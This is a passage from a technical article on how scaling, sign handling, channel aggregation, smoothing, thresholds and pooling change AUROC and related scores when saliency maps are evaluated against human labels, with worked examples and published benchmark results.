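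Percentile clipping replaces every score beyond a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate a picture. Clipping the eight pixels' scores to the range from −0.1 to 0.4 would tie A with B, and F with G and H, but the curve wouldn't change because each tie is between pixels with the same label. In the patch map from the second section, 495 background pixels outscored all 100 relevant ones. Capping every score at the level of the lowest relevant pixel would tie those background pixels with the relevant ones and raise the area from 0.95 to 0.975.

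A related step sets all scores below a percentile to zero. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes a procedure for brain scans that divides each map by its 99th-percentile value, which doesn't change the curve, and then either removes scores below the 80th, 90th, 95th or 99th percentile or removes none. Suppose a map of the knife in the previous section, which covers 400 of 10,000 pixels, is perfect and its pixels have distinct positive scores. A cut at the 95th percentile keeps the top 500 pixels, including the whole knife, so the area under the curve stays at 1. A cut at the 99th percentile keeps only 100 pixels, all on the knife. The other 300 knife pixels tie with the background at zero, and the area falls to ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½ = 0.625.

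The best threshold therefore depends on the size of the labelled region. The supplement to the neuroimaging study gives scores at the best threshold for each method and task. These scores show what a method can achieve, but someone with an unlabelled scan wouldn't know which threshold to choose.

### Dividing by a negative sum

Researchers sometimes divide each score by the sum of all the scores to express it as a share of the total. This leaves the curve unchanged as long as the sum is positive, as it is for the eight pixels, where it is 0.25. If H scored −1.2 instead of −0.8, the order would be the same, but the sum would be −0.15. Dividing by that sum would turn A into −6 and H into 8, reverse the whole ranking and change the area under the curve from 0.867 to 0.133.

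Integrated Gradients scores sum to the class score for the input minus the class score for the baseline, so the sum is negative whenever the input has the lower class score. In a large collection of maps, dividing by the sum would reverse the ranking of scores in some maps and leave it unchanged in the rest. This lowers the average AUROC, but not to a value near 0, which would make the error obvious. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids the problem.

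### Should evidence against the class count as relevant?

Taking absolute values changes the pixels' order more than rectification does. In the eight-pixel example, it moves H from last place to second. Whether this is an error depends on what the labels are meant to mark.

For example, a saliency map for the output "negative review" might score the words in "dull plot but a wonderful cast" as follows: "dull" 0.7, "plot" 0.1, "cast" 0.05, "a" 0, "but" −0.1 and "wonderful" −0.8. One annotator marks only "dull", as evidence that the review is negative. Another marks every word that bears on the sentiment, including "wonderful".

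| Treatment of signs | AUROC, evidence for "negative" | AUROC, all sentiment words |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rectified | 1 | 0.63 |
| Absolute values | 0.80 | 1 |

The map is the same in all six cases. With the first annotator's labels, taking absolute values turns a word that counts strongly against the output into a false positive. With the second annotator's labels, keeping the signs ranks one of the two relevant words last. Rectification is a compromise that moves "wonderful" up to a tie with the words that have no effect.

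So how signs are treated should depend on what the annotators were asked to mark. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* explains that it takes absolute values because its reference masks show where a relevant signal is present, not whether it raises or lowers the output. The tumour study used rectified maps. This suits labels that mark cancer cells, because a healthy cell that counts strongly against cancer should not rank among them.

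The meaning of a negative score also depends on the method. In Integrated Gradients, a negative score means that the part's change from baseline to input lowered the output. A negative gradient means only that making the pixel brighter would lower the output. If a network recognizes a black cat on snow, brightening the cat's fur may well make "cat" less likely, so the fur gets negative gradients even though it is the evidence for the class. Taking absolute values is reasonable for such a map, while rectifying it could set the cat's scores to zero.

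Absolute values hide mistakes about direction, even when the labels include evidence in both directions. The main network in *AttributionLab* counts the pixels of each colour in an image and outputs the most common colour. A pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's score, a pixel of a competing colour lowers it, and the background has no effect, so the correct sign of every pixel is known. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSHAP, which scores inputs by comparing the network's activity with that for a reference input. They adapted $F_1$ to continuous scores and required at least 0.5 to pass. DeepSHAP passed when they ignored signs, but failed when they tested only the positive contributions or only the negative ones. It had identified the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, which an ROC curve computed from absolute values would not have revealed.

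### Opposite rules in two benchmarks

Large comparisons have to choose one scaling rule for many methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight image networks, taking the absolute value of every score and then applying min-max scaling. The paper's reasons are that the methods' scores have very different scales, and that gradient methods produce signed scores while Grad-CAM and its relatives produce only positive ones. The protocol is meant to make the metrics measure where the relevance lies instead of arbitrary differences in scale.

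In LATEC, Klein and colleagues keep only positive attribution. They start from nearly the same observation and add that attention weights have no sign. But they argue that attention is useful as an explanation only if it highlights features the network uses for its prediction, so it should be judged as positive attribution, like everything else. They also scale each map separately, because some of their metrics have fixed thresholds or noise levels that depend on the size of the scores.

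Neither benchmark computes an AUROC against human labels, but applying their protocols to the eight pixels would give 0.667 and 0.80. The reason Nishankar and colleagues give, removing differences in scale, supports min-max scaling but not taking absolute values. Absolute values also change where the relevance lies, since a region that counted strongly against the class becomes a bright spot. LATEC's rule is better suited to finding evidence for a class, but it is hard to defend for raw gradients, for the reason the black cat illustrates. Klein and colleagues made an exception to it for the Grad-CAM family on transformer networks, where they used absolute activations because the maps would otherwise often have been empty.

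*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three treatments of attribution scores for heart recordings: scaled scores, absolute values and positive scores only. It uses the Dice score, another name for $F_1$, to measure alignment. No treatment was best throughout. Absolute values worked best for the standard 12-lead recordings. For attributions carried over from those recordings to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the heart's activity, scaled scores were clearly best, and absolute values lowered one rank correlation to −0.07. Attributions computed directly on the reconstruction did about equally well under several treatments.

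These are reasons to report a result under more than one treatment of signs. Picking the best treatment for each method after seeing the scores would favor methods whose maps happen to vary more.

### Three colours, one score

A pixel in a colour image consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a gradient method produces three scores per pixel. The label applies to the pixel as a whole, and researchers have to combine the scores before they can draw a curve. The way they do it can change the ranking completely, as three invented pixels show:

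| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5, −0.4, 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Q | 0, 0.55, 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| R | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Each rule puts the pixels in a different order. If Q is the only relevant pixel, the AUROC is 0.5 for the sum, 0 for the sum of absolute values, 1 for the largest absolute value and 0.5 for the root of summed squares. Using the mean instead of the sum doesn't change the order, because it divides every pixel's total by three.

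The order of steps matters here too. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reduces the channels to one score before taking absolute values. If it sums them, P's positive and negative scores mostly cancel, leaving 0.1 instead of the 0.9 it would get by taking absolute values first.

The same problem arises with words, on a larger scale. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, often hundreds of numbers long, and a gradient method scores each number. With Integrated Gradients, summing these scores over the embedding gives word scores that still add up to the change in the output. Taking the root of the summed squares loses both this property and the signs, so a word that strongly opposed the output looks the same as one that strongly supported it.

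### Smoothing, resizing and averaging over regions

Smoothing replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. The neuroimaging study smoothed its maps with a bell-shaped filter, 4 mm wide at half its height, to reduce noise and emphasize coherent patterns. Because each new score depends on neighbouring scores, no single function $g$ of the original score describes smoothing, and smoothing can reverse which of two pixels scores higher.

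Smoothing tends to favour maps of large objects and to penalize accurate maps of small ones. Suppose seven pixels in a row have scores of 0, 5, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 0, and smoothing replaces each score with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, counting anything beyond the edge as zero. The new scores are about 1.7, 1.7, 2.7, 2, 3, 2 and 1. If only the second pixel is relevant, the area under the curve falls from 1 to 0.25, because the isolated peak now scores lower than the plateau of three pixels. If the three plateau pixels are the relevant ones, the area rises from 0.75 to 0.83.

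Methods such as Grad-CAM compute their scores on a coarse grid, so their maps must be resized to match the image. Most networks in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues end in a grid of 7 × 7 cells, while the images measure 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. The simplest resizing method copies each cell's score to all its pixels, which leaves at most 49 distinct values. Bilinear interpolation removes most ties by blending the scores of neighbouring cells, but the order of the pixels between two cell centres then comes from the interpolation formula rather than the network.

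AUROC penalizes this coarseness only lightly. If a relevant object of 10 × 10 pixels lies inside the highest-scoring cell, copying gives its 100 pixels the same score as the other 924 in the cell. They still outscore the remaining 49,152 pixels in the image, so the AUROC is 0.99, but precision for that cell is less than 10%. In *AttributionLab*, too, resizing blurred the Grad-CAM maps and lowered their precision, but the maps still recovered much of the relevant area.

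*Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) proposes two measures of a map's structure that need no labels: the share of attribution that lies along the edge of the highlighted region, and how disorderly the scores are within small patches. The paper uses them because differences in structure can affect evaluation results. Computing both measures before and after resizing or smoothing would be a simple way to see how much those steps have altered a map.

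Averaging over regions creates ties. LIME, for example, gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so its map can follow an outline only as closely as the patches do. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME with three segmentation algorithms on the same hand-built network. LIME did not reach an $F_1$ of 0.5 with Felzenszwalb, reached 0.5 but not 0.6 with Quickshift, and reached 0.6 with SAM, a large pretrained segmentation model.

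When the label applies to a whole region or word, the choice between a sum, a mean and a maximum matters again. Summing ranks a word split into two pieces that each score 0.5 above a one-piece word that scores 0.7, while taking the mean or maximum ranks it below. Sums favour long words and large regions simply because of their size.

### Measures with a fixed threshold

Strictly increasing scaling doesn't change measures that depend only on the order of the scores. It can change others, such as IoU and $F_1$ with a fixed threshold. The next table shows the results of applying a threshold of 0.5 to the eight pixels and to two versions with an outlier.

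| Scores | Scaling | Pixels selected | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | A | 0.33 | 0.867 |
| Original | min-max | A, B, D | 0.50 | 0.867 |
| H lowered to −8 | min-max | all except H | 0.43 | 0.867 |
| A raised to 9 | min-max | A | 0.33 | 0.867 |

When H drops to −8, min-max scaling assigns it 0 and squeezes the other seven pixels into the range from 0.86 to 1. A threshold that used to separate the bright pixels from the dim ones now admits nearly all of them. A high outlier instead pushes all the other pixels towards 0.

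*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found this problem in real images. In this task, researchers train a network only on the names of objects, then locate each object by applying one threshold to the class activation maps (the forerunners of Grad-CAM) of all the images. Many of the maps had a few very low values, which raised all the other values under min-max scaling, so the shared threshold was too low and included background. Dividing by the maximum and ignoring negative values avoided this, but it doesn't protect against high outliers. Dividing the eight pixels' scores by their maximum and applying a threshold of 0.4 selects A and B, for an IoU of 0.67. If A scores 9, the same threshold selects only A, and the IoU is 0.33.

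Users may leave such choices to software defaults. The Python library teex accepts maps scaled from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and by default computes $F_1$ by selecting every pixel above 0.01. Dividing the eight pixel values by 0.9 leaves A, B and D above this threshold, and $F_1$ is 0.67. Min-max scaling leaves every pixel except H above it, and $F_1$ is 0.60. According to one line of the documentation, teex computes AUC from the pixel values themselves, but another line lists AUC among the scores computed after thresholding. It is worth checking which is correct, because thresholding the map divided by 0.9 at 0.01 would lower its AUC from 0.867 to 0.73.

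Relevance mass accuracy has no threshold, but it depends on where zero lies. Dividing the scores by a positive constant doesn't change it, but subtracting their minimum does. The nearly uniform map from the second section, with scores of 0.501 and 0.500, has a relevance mass accuracy of only 0.375. Min-max scaling turns these scores into 1 and 0 and raises the measure to 1, while the AUROC is 1 before and after.

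## How does scaling change a curve pooled over many maps?

Researchers usually evaluate hundreds of maps and can summarize the results as one number in two ways. The mean per-map AUROC is the average of the areas computed within each map. The pooled AUROC is the area under a single curve drawn from the parts of all the maps together. Applying a different strictly increasing scaling to each map doesn't change the mean per-map AUROC, because each map's area stays the same. It can change the pooled AUROC a great deal, because that area also depends on how parts of different maps rank against each other.

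Averaging the true positive rates of the per-map curves at each false positive rate gives a single mean curve without pooling. The area under it is the mean per-map AUROC. Unlike a point on the pooled curve, which corresponds to one threshold for the whole collection, a point on the mean curve corresponds to a different threshold in each map.

### Most comparisons are between maps

Suppose there are $K$ maps. Map $k$ has $m_k$ relevant and $n_k$ irrelevant parts, and the whole collection has $M$ relevant and $N$ irrelevant ones. As for a single map, the pooled AUROC is the share of correctly ordered pairs, here out of $MN$. Now sort these pairs by the map $k$ that the relevant part comes from and the map $l$ that the irrelevant part comes from. Each combination contains $m_k n_l$ pairs. If $A_{kl}$ is the AUROC computed from those pairs alone, then

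$$\text{pooled AUROC} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \frac{m_k\, n_l}{M N}\, A_{kl}.$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the per-map areas, and all the others compare two different maps. If every map has the same number of relevant parts and the same number of irrelevant parts, each of the $K^2$ terms has a weight of $1/K^2$, so the $K$ per-map areas have a combined weight of $1/K$. Comparisons within a map therefore make up half of the total with two maps, but only 1% with 100 maps. Scaling each map separately can change the result of any comparison between different maps, which make up the other 99%.

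When the maps differ in size or in their proportion of relevant pixels, the share of comparisons within maps is $\sum_k m_k n_k / (MN)$. Large maps contribute most to this share, because a map with ten times as many pixels as another, and the same proportion of relevant ones, has a hundred times as many pairs. The mean per-map AUROC weights both maps equally.

The formula comes from research on the fairness of risk scores, where Kallus and Zhou (2019) proved it for groups of people (*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*). Sudjianto and Liu (2025) derive it for clusters of data (*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*). They call it the first such decomposition to their knowledge, but it is the same as Kallus and Zhou's result.

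The terms can differ widely in real data. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the dataset behind COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and scored people higher the less likely they were to do so. The AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so the model seemed about equally good for both groups. But a Black defendant who had not reoffended outscored a white defendant who had committed a violent offence in only 60% of pairs. With the groups exchanged, the figure was 81%. A second model, trained with an algorithm designed for ranking, had nearly the same gap. The same can happen when some saliency maps are fainter than others. The relevant parts of a faint map may score above its own irrelevant parts but below the irrelevant parts of brighter maps.

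The pooled area can also be high when one map ranks its items poorly. In an invented example from Sudjianto and Liu, one cluster has positive items with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative item with 0.4. The other has a positive item with 0.6 and negative items with 0.7 and 0.3. The separate areas are 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75, but the pooled area is 0.89 because every comparison between clusters happens to be correct. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased medical labels, points out that the overall area can reach 1 only if every within-group and cross-group area is 1, so only a pooled area of exactly 1 rules out this problem.

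### Two perfect maps that pool to 0.75

Two maps might each have two relevant and two irrelevant parts, with each score in the second map a tenth of the corresponding score in the first.

| Map | Relevant, raw | Irrelevant, raw | Relevant, divided by maximum | Irrelevant, divided by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10, 8 | 4, 2 | 1, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Two | 1, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.2 |

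Each map has an AUROC of 1 on its own. Pooling the raw scores gives four relevant and four irrelevant parts, which form 16 pairs. The eight pairs within a map are ranked correctly, as are the four that compare map one's relevant parts with map two's irrelevant parts. The other four are ranked wrongly because map two's relevant parts score 1 and 0.8, while map one's irrelevant parts score 4 and 2. The pooled AUROC is therefore 12/16, or 0.75. Dividing each map by its own maximum makes the two maps identical and raises the pooled AUROC to 1.

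Two perfect maps of equal make-up can't pool to less than 0.75. To see why, take one relevant and one irrelevant part from each map. If map two's relevant part scores below map one's irrelevant part, then map one's relevant part is higher still, and map two's irrelevant part is lower still. Map one's relevant part must therefore outscore map two's irrelevant part. At most one of the two cross-comparisons can be wrong, so $A_{12} + A_{21} \ge 1$. Applying this to every pair of maps in a collection of $K$ perfect maps gives

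$$\text{pooled AUROC} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2K}.$$

The pooled area reaches this minimum when no two maps' score ranges overlap. For 100 maps the minimum is 0.505, so a method could rank the parts of every picture perfectly and still have a pooled area close to the 0.5 expected from random scores.

### A map with nothing to find

Suppose map two instead comes from a picture that contains nothing relevant, and its scores are 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The collection then has two relevant parts, which score 10 and 8, and six irrelevant ones, which makes 12 relevant-irrelevant pairs. Both relevant parts have higher raw scores than every irrelevant part, so the pooled area is 1.

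Dividing each map's scores by their maximum turns the faint map's scores into 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and map one's relevant parts now score 1 and 0.8. The part at 1 ties with the top of the faint map and scores higher in its other five comparisons. The part at 0.8 scores lower than the top of the faint map and higher in its other five comparisons. Counting the tie as half, the total is 10.5 out of 12, so the area falls to 0.875. Min-max scaling gives the same result.

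The same scaling raised the pooled area from 0.75 to 1 in one case and lowered it from 1 to 0.875 in the other. Both times, it removed a difference in strength between the maps. That difference had lowered the pooled area when both maps were perfect, but it was the most useful information in the scores when only one of the pictures contained an object.

### One rule for all the maps

Every point on a pooled curve applies one threshold to all the maps, so each kind of scaling amounts to a different rule for selecting parts:

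- With raw scores, or scores divided by one number for the whole collection, as in the tumour study, the rule selects every part above a fixed score.
- With each map divided by its own maximum, it selects every part that reaches a fixed fraction of that map's peak.
- With min-max scaling, it selects every part that lies a fixed fraction of the way from the map's lowest score to its highest.
- With ranks within each map, it selects a fixed share of every map, such as the top tenth.

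The right threshold rule depends on how people will use the maps. Software that marks suspicious cells on any slide needs something like a fixed score threshold, because marking the top tenth of every slide would also mark cells on healthy slides. Someone who views one heatmap at a time, with the colours stretched to fit it, is in effect using a fraction of that map's peak or range. Pooling the raw scores would compare them across maps, which this person never does.

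Replacing scores with ranks removes every difference in scale between maps, but it makes the pooled curve depend on the size of the labelled object. Suppose two maps of 100 pixels each score every relevant pixel above every irrelevant one, and that one map has 40 relevant pixels and the other has one. If the scores in each map are replaced with ranks from 1 to 100, the 40 relevant pixels in the first map have ranks 61 to 100, while the irrelevant pixels in the second have ranks 1 to 99. Many of those irrelevant pixels now outrank relevant pixels in the first map, and the area under the pooled curve is 0.88. This happens because a threshold on ranks selects the same share of pixels from both maps, while separating the relevant pixels perfectly would require selecting 40% of the first map and 1% of the second.

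### When is a stronger map stronger evidence?

Keeping the differences in strength between maps makes sense if they reflect how much evidence the model detected in each picture. Integrated Gradients roughly meets this condition, because its scores add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline input. If the output means the same thing for every picture, a faint map usually means that the picture barely raised the model's output for the class.

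With plain gradients, a faint map can come from a confident prediction. Many classifiers first compute an unbounded number $z$, called a logit, and turn it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability at each pixel is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is the same for every pixel of a picture, so a per-map AUROC is identical for both outputs. But the factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided, at $z = 0$, and about 0.0066 when it is nearly certain, at $z = 5$. Explaining the probability instead of the logit therefore makes the confident prediction's map almost 38 times fainter relative to the undecided one's, and a pooled area would penalize it for this.

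Text has a similar problem with length. Attention weights usually sum to 1 over a text, so words in longer texts get less weight on average. Suppose a fifth of the words in every review are relevant, and a network always gives a relevant word four times the weight of an irrelevant one. In a review of 10 words, relevant words get 0.25 and irrelevant words 0.0625. In a review of 200 words, they get 0.0125 and 0.0031. Each review's map has an AUROC of 1. But in a collection of twenty short reviews and one long one, all 40 relevant words in the long review score below all 160 irrelevant words in the short ones. These make up a quarter of all pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant word, so the pooled area is 0.75. Multiplying each weight by the number of words in its review restores the area to 1.

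Integrated Gradients also has this problem whenever a similar total is spread over more words, even though that total is meaningful. A map's total may therefore be comparable between inputs even when its individual scores aren't.

A researcher can check for such effects by comparing each map's strength with the size of the model's output and the length of the input. Examining the terms of the decomposition also helps, and Sudjianto and Liu suggest displaying all the $A_{kl}$ values as a matrix or heatmap. In a large collection, sorting the maps by strength or length first would make it easy to see whether the faint maps do worst in these comparisons.

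### Rankings that depend on the scaling

The best evidence that the choice matters in practice comes from weakly supervised object localization, in which networks learn only from the names of objects. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers in this field scale each map separately because score statistics differ vastly between images. Some divide by the maximum and others use min-max scaling.

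For pictures with masks, Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of the test pictures and compute average precision. Average precision depends on the same pooled ranking as AUROC, so scaling affects it in the same way. For pictures with boxes, they use the single threshold that works best for the whole test set, so the result also depends on whether the maps are comparable with each other.

A longer version of the paper, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), lists the scaling used for earlier results. For two methods, ACoL and CutMix, the published descriptions implied division by the maximum, but the code used min-max scaling.

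Choe and colleagues then evaluated the methods with both kinds of scaling. The baseline is the class activation map (CAM), and the five later methods change the network or its training so that the map covers more of the object. The table shows results for photographs of birds, averaged over three networks. In this version of the benchmark, they pooled the pixels within each bird species and averaged over the 200 species.

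| Method | Min-max scaling | Division by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, average precision in % | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Hide-and-seek, difference from CAM | −1.9 | +0.5 |
| ACoL, difference from CAM | −5.5 | −7.0 |
| SPG, difference from CAM | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| ADL, difference from CAM | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| CutMix, difference from CAM | −1.0 | +1.1 |

None of the later methods beats CAM when the scores are min-max scaled, but three of them do when the scores are divided by the maximum. The choice of scaling would have made no difference if the AUROC had been computed for each map and then averaged.

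Choe and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the later methods hadn't improved much on CAM under either scaling. With division by the maximum, only CutMix beat CAM on average over three datasets, and only by 0.2 points. Their caution seems right, since CutMix's lead on the birds also varied between networks, from +3.3 to −0.8. But the table shows that scaling alone can determine whether a paper reports a small improvement or a small loss.

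The benchmark also includes a blob in the middle of every picture as a baseline. It scored 55.9% with both kinds of scaling, because its maps are all identical and scaling each one separately changes them all in the same way.

### Very low values that brighten the background

*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* attributes much of the difference to the problem described in the previous section, where a few very low scores raise all the others under min-max scaling.

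For example, two maps might each have object pixels at 0.4 and 0.2 and a background pixel at 0.1, with a second background pixel at 0 in the first map and −0.4 in the second. Pooling the raw scores gives an area under the curve of 1. Min-max scaling moves the 0.1 background pixel to 0.25 in the first map and 0.625 in the second. The second map's background pixel now scores higher than the first map's weaker object pixel, which moves to 0.5. This puts one of the 16 object-background pairs in the wrong order, so the area falls to 0.94. Dividing each map by its maximum avoids the error because it keeps zero at zero.

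The paper compares four ways of scaling each map. Three are min-max scaling, division by the maximum, and an older variant of min-max scaling that uses the 90th percentile in place of the maximum. The fourth, which the paper introduces, is inferior value removal. It subtracts a low or middle percentile instead of the minimum, then divides by the new maximum. The bird columns show the percentage of pictures with a correctly placed box, and the OpenImages columns, for everyday photographs, show the average precision of pooled pixels.

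| Scaling of each map | CAM, birds | Hide-and-seek, birds | CAM, OpenImages | Hide-and-seek, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 61.1 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 57.4 |
| Min-max with 90th percentile | 60.2 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 55.5 |
| Division by the maximum | 62.4 | 65.4 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| Inferior value removal | 64.3 | 67.9 | 60.6 | 58.6 |

On the bird dataset, CAM leads Hide-and-seek by half a point with min-max scaling but trails it by three points with division by the maximum. Inferior value removal works best on this dataset, and division by the maximum works best on OpenImages, where the lowest scores varied much less from picture to picture than the highest ones.

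Two further observations support the explanation. With min-max scaling, localization failed for almost every bird picture whose lowest score was below −0.07. And when the researchers set the classifier's negative weights to zero, which removes a source of very low scores, the advantage of dividing by the maximum disappeared. On the birds, Hide-and-seek then scored 75.3 with min-max scaling and 74.9 with division by the maximum.

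The new method's results call for some caution because the researchers used labelled validation pictures to choose the percentile. The best choice ranged from the 45th to the 60th percentile on the birds and from the 25th to the 35th on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On OpenImages, any removal made the results worse. A user without labels wouldn't know which percentile to pick. The paper also doesn't independently confirm the earlier benchmark, since Choe co-wrote the paper and it uses the same data and evaluation code.

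### Why the maximum is an unstable divisor

Dividing a map by its maximum lets a single pixel set the scale of the whole map. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, encountered this problem in a different test, where they gave some of a network's layers random weights and measured how much the saliency maps changed. The test required putting maps from different methods on a common scale.

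Binder and colleagues argue that the maximum is a poor choice for scaling maps that will be compared, because it doesn't approach a fixed value as a map gets larger. As the number of random draws from a normal distribution increases, the median converges but the maximum keeps growing, averaging about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws and 3.9 for 10,000. The maximum also varies more from sample to sample than quantiles nearer the middle, because few scores lie at the edge of the distribution. They accept dividing by the maximum to display a map, where the colours need a bounded range.

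They divide by the root mean square instead. For a map with $P$ parts, the scaled scores are

$$\tilde a_i = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1P \sum_{j=1}^{P} a_j^2}}.$$

They prefer this to the standard deviation because in most saliency methods a score of zero means that the pixel contributed nothing. The standard deviation measures distances from the map's mean, which has no such meaning.

The root mean square is much less sensitive to a single pixel than the maximum is. Suppose a map of 10,000 pixels has a root mean square of 1 and a highest score of 4. If that one pixel jumps to 100, the maximum becomes 25 times as large, while the root mean square grows only by a factor of 1.4. Dividing by the maximum would then give every other pixel a twenty-fifth of its former scaled score, so it would rank below some pixels in other maps that it used to outrank.

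A steadier divisor still erases the differences in strength between maps. In the example with nothing to find, dividing by the root mean square gives a pooled area of 0.92, which is better than 0.875 but lower than the area of 1 from the raw scores.

### Maps with only one kind of label

A healthy slide has no cancer cells, and a close-up photograph may show only the object. For such a map, $m_k n_k = 0$, so it contains no pairs and the per-map AUROC is undefined. Statisticians have the same problem when patients are grouped into clusters. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* computes the agreement between predictions and outcomes separately in each cluster and, for yes/no outcomes, counts a pair of patients as usable only if one had the event and the other did not.

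The usual solution is to leave these maps out of the mean. This is reasonable as long as the paper reports how many were left out, but the mean doesn't measure false alarms on pictures with nothing to find. Setting the missing areas to 0.5 is worse. If 60 maps have a mean area of 0.9 and 40 have no relevant parts, the overall mean would be 0.74, and much of the drop would reflect only how many empty pictures the dataset contains.

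The pooled AUROC does include maps without relevant parts, because it compares their irrelevant parts with the relevant parts of the other maps. In the small example above, eight of the 12 pairs involved the empty picture. Including these maps is an advantage if the maps' strengths are comparable, but scaling each map separately removes that advantage because it gives every empty picture a bright peak.

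It may be clearer to evaluate the two tasks separately. The mean per-map AUROC measures the ranking within pictures that have both kinds of label. A second AUROC, computed from one score per picture, such as the sum or maximum of the scores in its map, measures whether pictures with something relevant get stronger maps than pictures without.

### How certain is the number?

A collection of 20 pictures with 10,000 pixels each contains 200,000 scores but far fewer independent observations. Neighbouring pixels have similar scores and usually the same label, and a single source of model error in one picture can affect thousands of pixels.

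Ignoring this makes results look far more precise than they are. Suppose 100 pixels in each of the 20 pictures are relevant. If all the pixels were independent, the pooled area of a random map would have a standard deviation of 0.0065, by the formula given for the tumour cells. But if the per-map areas differ between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of their mean is $0.15/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.034, about five times as large.

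Medical researchers have the same problem when they take several measurements from one patient or animal. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws new samples from the data with replacement and measures how much the result varies. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a paper on a diagnostic test for pigs, warns that the traditional bootstrap ignores the correlation between repeated observations. As a result, the bootstrap's confidence intervals contain the true area under the curve less often than they should.

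The remedy is to resample whole clusters. *Imaging-Based Pre-Operative Differentiation of Ovarian Tumours*, a study in which some patients had several lesions, drew patients rather than lesions, 1,000 times, and took its 95% interval from the resulting areas. For saliency maps, each repetition draws as many maps as the collection has, with replacement, keeps all the parts of each drawn map together, and recomputes the mean per-map or pooled area. The middle 95% of the areas from 1,000 repetitions form the interval. If several maps come from the same patient, the procedure draws patients instead of maps.

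To compare two saliency methods with this procedure, a researcher should apply both to the same drawn maps and record the difference each time. Some pictures are hard for every method, so the methods' separate intervals may overlap widely even if one method is better on nearly every picture.

Resampling whole maps can also shift the pooled area when the collection is small. A map that is drawn twice is compared with its own copy, which adds comparisons within a single map. With $K$ maps of equal make-up, the expected share of comparisons within the same original map rises from $1/K$ to $(2K-1)/K^2$. For 500 maps, the share rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, which hardly matters. For five maps, the number of tiles per cancer in the tumour study, it rises from 20% to 36%, which can noticeably shift the area. Five maps also allow only 126 different resamples, so an interval based on them would be rough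 however many times the researcher repeated the draw.

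## Can agreement with human labels show that a map is faithful to the model?

The formula for AUROC doesn't include the model. To conclude that a map is faithful because it has a high AUROC against human labels, a researcher also has to assume something about what the model relies on.

### Four cases behind a high or low area

Take a network that names bird species, with labels that outline the bird. The network may rely on the bird, or on something else, such as the water behind it. The map may report this correctly or wrongly. Counting a map as correct if it highlights whichever of the two the network relies on gives four cases:

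| | Map is correct | Map is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the bird | high area | low area |
| Network relies on the water | low area | high area |

A high area under the ROC curve can come from a correct map of a network that relies on the bird or a wrong map of a network that relies on the water. A low area can come from a correct map of the network that relies on the water or a wrong map of the one that relies on the bird. Real networks may use both bird and water to different degrees, and a map can be wrong in its details, so any given area has even more possible explanations.

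Whether a high area makes faithfulness more likely depends on the alternative method. Suppose 70% of bird networks rely on the bird. A faithful method gets a high area for 70% of them, while a method that always outlines the most conspicuous object gets one for all of them. Someone who considers the two methods equally likely should, after seeing a high area, lower the probability of the faithful one from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or 41%.

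If the areas stay high as more networks are tested, the method is less likely to be faithful. The probability that ten independently chosen networks all rely on the bird is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so a faithful method would probably disagree with the labels for at least one of them.

A high area does count against a method that produces noise, because noise would almost never get one. If the faithful method, the outlining method and the noise method each start with a probability of one third, a high area raises the first to 41% and the second to 59%, and nearly rules out the third. The random heatmaps in the tumour study were a noise baseline, so beating them did not rule out the outlining method.

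### Good scores without a model

Segmentation software can trace a bird from the pixels alone and get an area under the ROC curve close to 1 against outline labels, regardless of which network the map is supposed to explain.

An edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply, is cruder but can also beat chance. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, a bird might cover 2,000 in front of a fairly plain sky. If the detector marks 800 of the bird's pixels and 400 of the other 8,000, the formula for two-valued maps gives an area of (1 + 0.40 − 0.05)/2, or 0.675. If the bird were in front of dense branches, the detector might mark 4,000 background pixels, and the area would fall to 0.45.

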